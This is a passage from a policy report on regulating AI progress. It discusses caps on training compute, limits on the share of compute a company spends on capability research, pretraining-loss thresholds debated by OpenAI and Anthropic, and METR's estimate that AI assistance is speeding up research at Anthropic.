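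Measured in logarithms, the gain at fixed compute is about three-quarters of the gain the company would normally report. Davidson thinks the difference is small because companies probably compare each model with a recent one, not with a design from ten years earlier. On this estimate, a freeze at today's scale would leave most software progress intact. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a cap far below today's scale, which would take away compute that existing methods depend on.

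### An international cap on training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 proposal, would set a cap of that lower kind. According to Forethought, it would limit training runs to 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. A run of that size would cost about $5 million at the H100 prices used earlier.

The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under the cap in 4.2 years. The agreement would therefore also restrict research on algorithms, a step that its text calls "controversial and normally a bad idea".

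Forethought argues that scale-dependence weakens the case for restricting research. It estimates that for runs held at 10^18 operations, the compute needed halves every 13 months. At that rate, it would take 7.2 years for the same ability to fit under the cap. Patel and Han measured a 1.57-fold yearly gain in small models from better methods and data together, which would make it about 10 years. Both rates come from runs at least 100,000 times smaller than the cap, so the true figure for a limit of 10^24 operations could be nearer to four years. Even so, a government would have several years before it had to decide whether to restrict research as well.

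Slowing algorithmic progress while letting compute grow looks much harder. *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, would attempt this, allowing the largest training runs to grow from 10^26 to 10^32 operations by 2035. Forethought expects the slowdown to fail if the most important methods are scale-dependent, because larger runs would keep making new methods more valuable and easier to notice.

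A cap of 10^24 FLOP on training compute would not affect most of the narrow systems described in earlier sections. AlphaFold 2, the vision models and the learned weather models were all trained with far less. Evo 2 used more than twice the cap and ESM3 slightly exceeded it, so a cap on every kind of model would have prohibited both. The agreement is aimed at superintelligence, and these two models predict DNA and proteins, so whether the cap should apply to them is a separate decision.

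### Limits on the share used for research

A company can do a great deal of research without any single run above 10^24 operations. Larsen and Dean would limit the total compute a company uses for research on new capabilities, and let it use the rest of its chips to serve customers.

To account for its compute, the company logs every job on its chips, including the chip-hours used, the type of chip, who started the job and which model or code it ran. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. It then sorts the jobs by purpose, partly with AI and partly by hand, and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor checks the totals.

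Research on capabilities includes experiments with algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training stronger models, and running AI models to help with any of these. A project that improves both safety and capability counts as capability research. The boundary is hard to draw, so Larsen and Dean suggest that each disclosure describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company placed outside it. In their example, a company without a limit uses its chips like this:

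| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers, where the results go back into training | 2% |
| Other serving of customers | 19% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Without the limit, capability research (the first two rows) uses 66% of compute. With the limit, its share falls to 20%, and the share for serving customers rises to 51%. For a company with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, this would cut capability research from about 22 million chip-hours every two weeks to 6.7 million.

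The reduced budget is still enormous by the standard of Barnett's list. If the chips run at 30% of their top speed, 6.7 million chip-hours provide 7 × 10^24 operations, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-V3's final training run used. The company could repeat the transformer paper's experiments about 180,000 times. Such a limit would therefore hardly affect small experiments, but it would make the company choose among its large ones, which matter most if the biggest gains depend on scale.

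A fixed share also lets the compute used for research grow with the company's total. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a company's chips grew at that rate, one year of growth would offset the cut from 66% to 20%. Its research would stay about a year behind where it would have been without the cut, and the gap would widen only if slower research also slowed later research or if regulators lowered the share.

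*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) tentatively proposes tighter limits. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research share, so they would have little reason to use it for secret work on capabilities, and auditors would not have to judge what counts as safety research. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a cut from 66% to 5% amounts to a delay of a little over two years.

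The same proposal includes an alternative that doesn't limit compute. Companies would have to wait, perhaps nine months after a model finishes training, before using it to automate AI research. This would slow software progress directly by keeping the newest AI systems out of that research.

All these limits are meant for frontier companies. A university group or small firm working on proteins or weather could continue, but it might get fewer new methods from those companies, since such narrow fields have borrowed heavily from general AI research. If the companies had to publish more of their work, some methods might reach smaller developers sooner.

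### Limits based on pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a limit that better algorithms can't get around. He argues that companies should track how well their models predict text and use this measure in shared safety standards. They would agree on a level of loss (prediction error) and promise not to go below it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as a better way to monitor models than reading their chains of thought.

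A loss limit, unlike a limit on operations, treats two models the same if they predict text equally well, even if one took a tenth of the compute to train. A developer who found a way to reach a given loss with less compute therefore could not use it to train a stronger base model within the limit.

According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the pace of 2022 to 2025, but less than five months at the pace that Cotra and Denain calculated for 2026. At the faster pace, companies would have little time to agree on a limit before reaching that range.

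Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4, 2026. He welcomed the data and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. First, it does not account for reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Second, a company can change its model's measured loss by changing how it trains or tests the model. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

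Companies' losses are also hard to compare. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so Kaplan considers only the slopes of the curves comparable. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200, but one splits it into 1,500 tokens and the other into 2,000, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.60. Companies could make the losses comparable by dividing total loss by the number of characters and using a shared set of secret test passages, but someone would have to keep those passages out of every company's training data.

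Pachocki allowed for some of this by proposing limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Anthropic wants to track overall capability, the ability to escape monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that loss leaves out at least half of what matters but still considers it useful. He quotes a METR employee who thinks loss is a much better measure than compute alone, because efficiency seems to be a large part of the recent acceleration.

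A loss limit would work best alongside a limit on compute for reinforcement learning, since the two restrict different stages of training. Neither limit would work unless someone checked compliance. OpenAI's leaders name no outside verifier in their essay endorsing common limits, whereas Kaplan suggests in his reply that evaluators work inside the companies.

### Faster progress in 2026

Anthropic had already let an outside evaluator, METR, study its pace of progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staff numbers. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute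 did not explain the speedup. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance explained about 80% of it.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative.

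A forum contributor has proposed a different cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has continued since 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may just have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025, which is consistent with this explanation. Under both explanations, the speedup comes from better methods, but reasoning training would increase the speed of progress only once, while AI assistance could keep increasing it.

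The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss has a similar rival explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, it applied two years of accumulated research and a large reserve of compute at once. If that is right, a temporary cap on compute could be followed by a similar jump. Researchers could keep finding methods in small experiments during the cap, and the company could use all of them in its first large run afterward.

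### When AI systems do the research

More AI-led research would weaken a threshold based on training compute. Suppose it raised efficiency gains from threefold to ninefold a year. An ability that now takes 10^26 operations to train could then be trained under a cap of 10^24 in 2.1 years instead of 4.2, so legislators would have half as long to adjust the cap.

The same change could strengthen limits on a company's total compute, because AI researchers, unlike human ones, need AI chips to think as well as to run experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. Larsen and Dean would count this use toward the research limit. A company at its limit would then have to choose between running more AI researchers and running more experiments.

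Whether AI-led research could keep accelerating without more hardware depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate using Epoch AI's capability index. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so efficiency grows in proportion to effort. They also estimate that each unit of growth in efficiency, measured in natural logarithms, adds about 6.5 points to the index. For the process to sustain itself, each point must therefore raise research effort by at least

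1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 15%.

Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a rise of about 16 points on the index. That is a gain of ln(4) ÷ 16, or about 9%, per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true gain per point is probably even further below the 15% needed. But it seems to be rising, and the calculation depends on several inputs that nobody has measured well.

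Anthropic's safety policy has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thought METR's findings already met that threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

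Experiments could still become the bottleneck. If AI systems produce ten times as many ideas but the company can test no more than before, progress speeds up only to the extent that the systems get better at choosing what to test. Attempts to measure how well research labor can substitute for experimental compute have been inconclusive. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but that finding concerns a company with a very large and growing supply of chips, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if the company's compute were capped.

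AI agents reached a limit sooner on a much smaller problem, when METR had them try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their results leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while extra spending on human researchers kept bringing gains for longer. Small developers can afford that much, so they may get the easy improvements from AI-led research even if they can't afford the harder ones.
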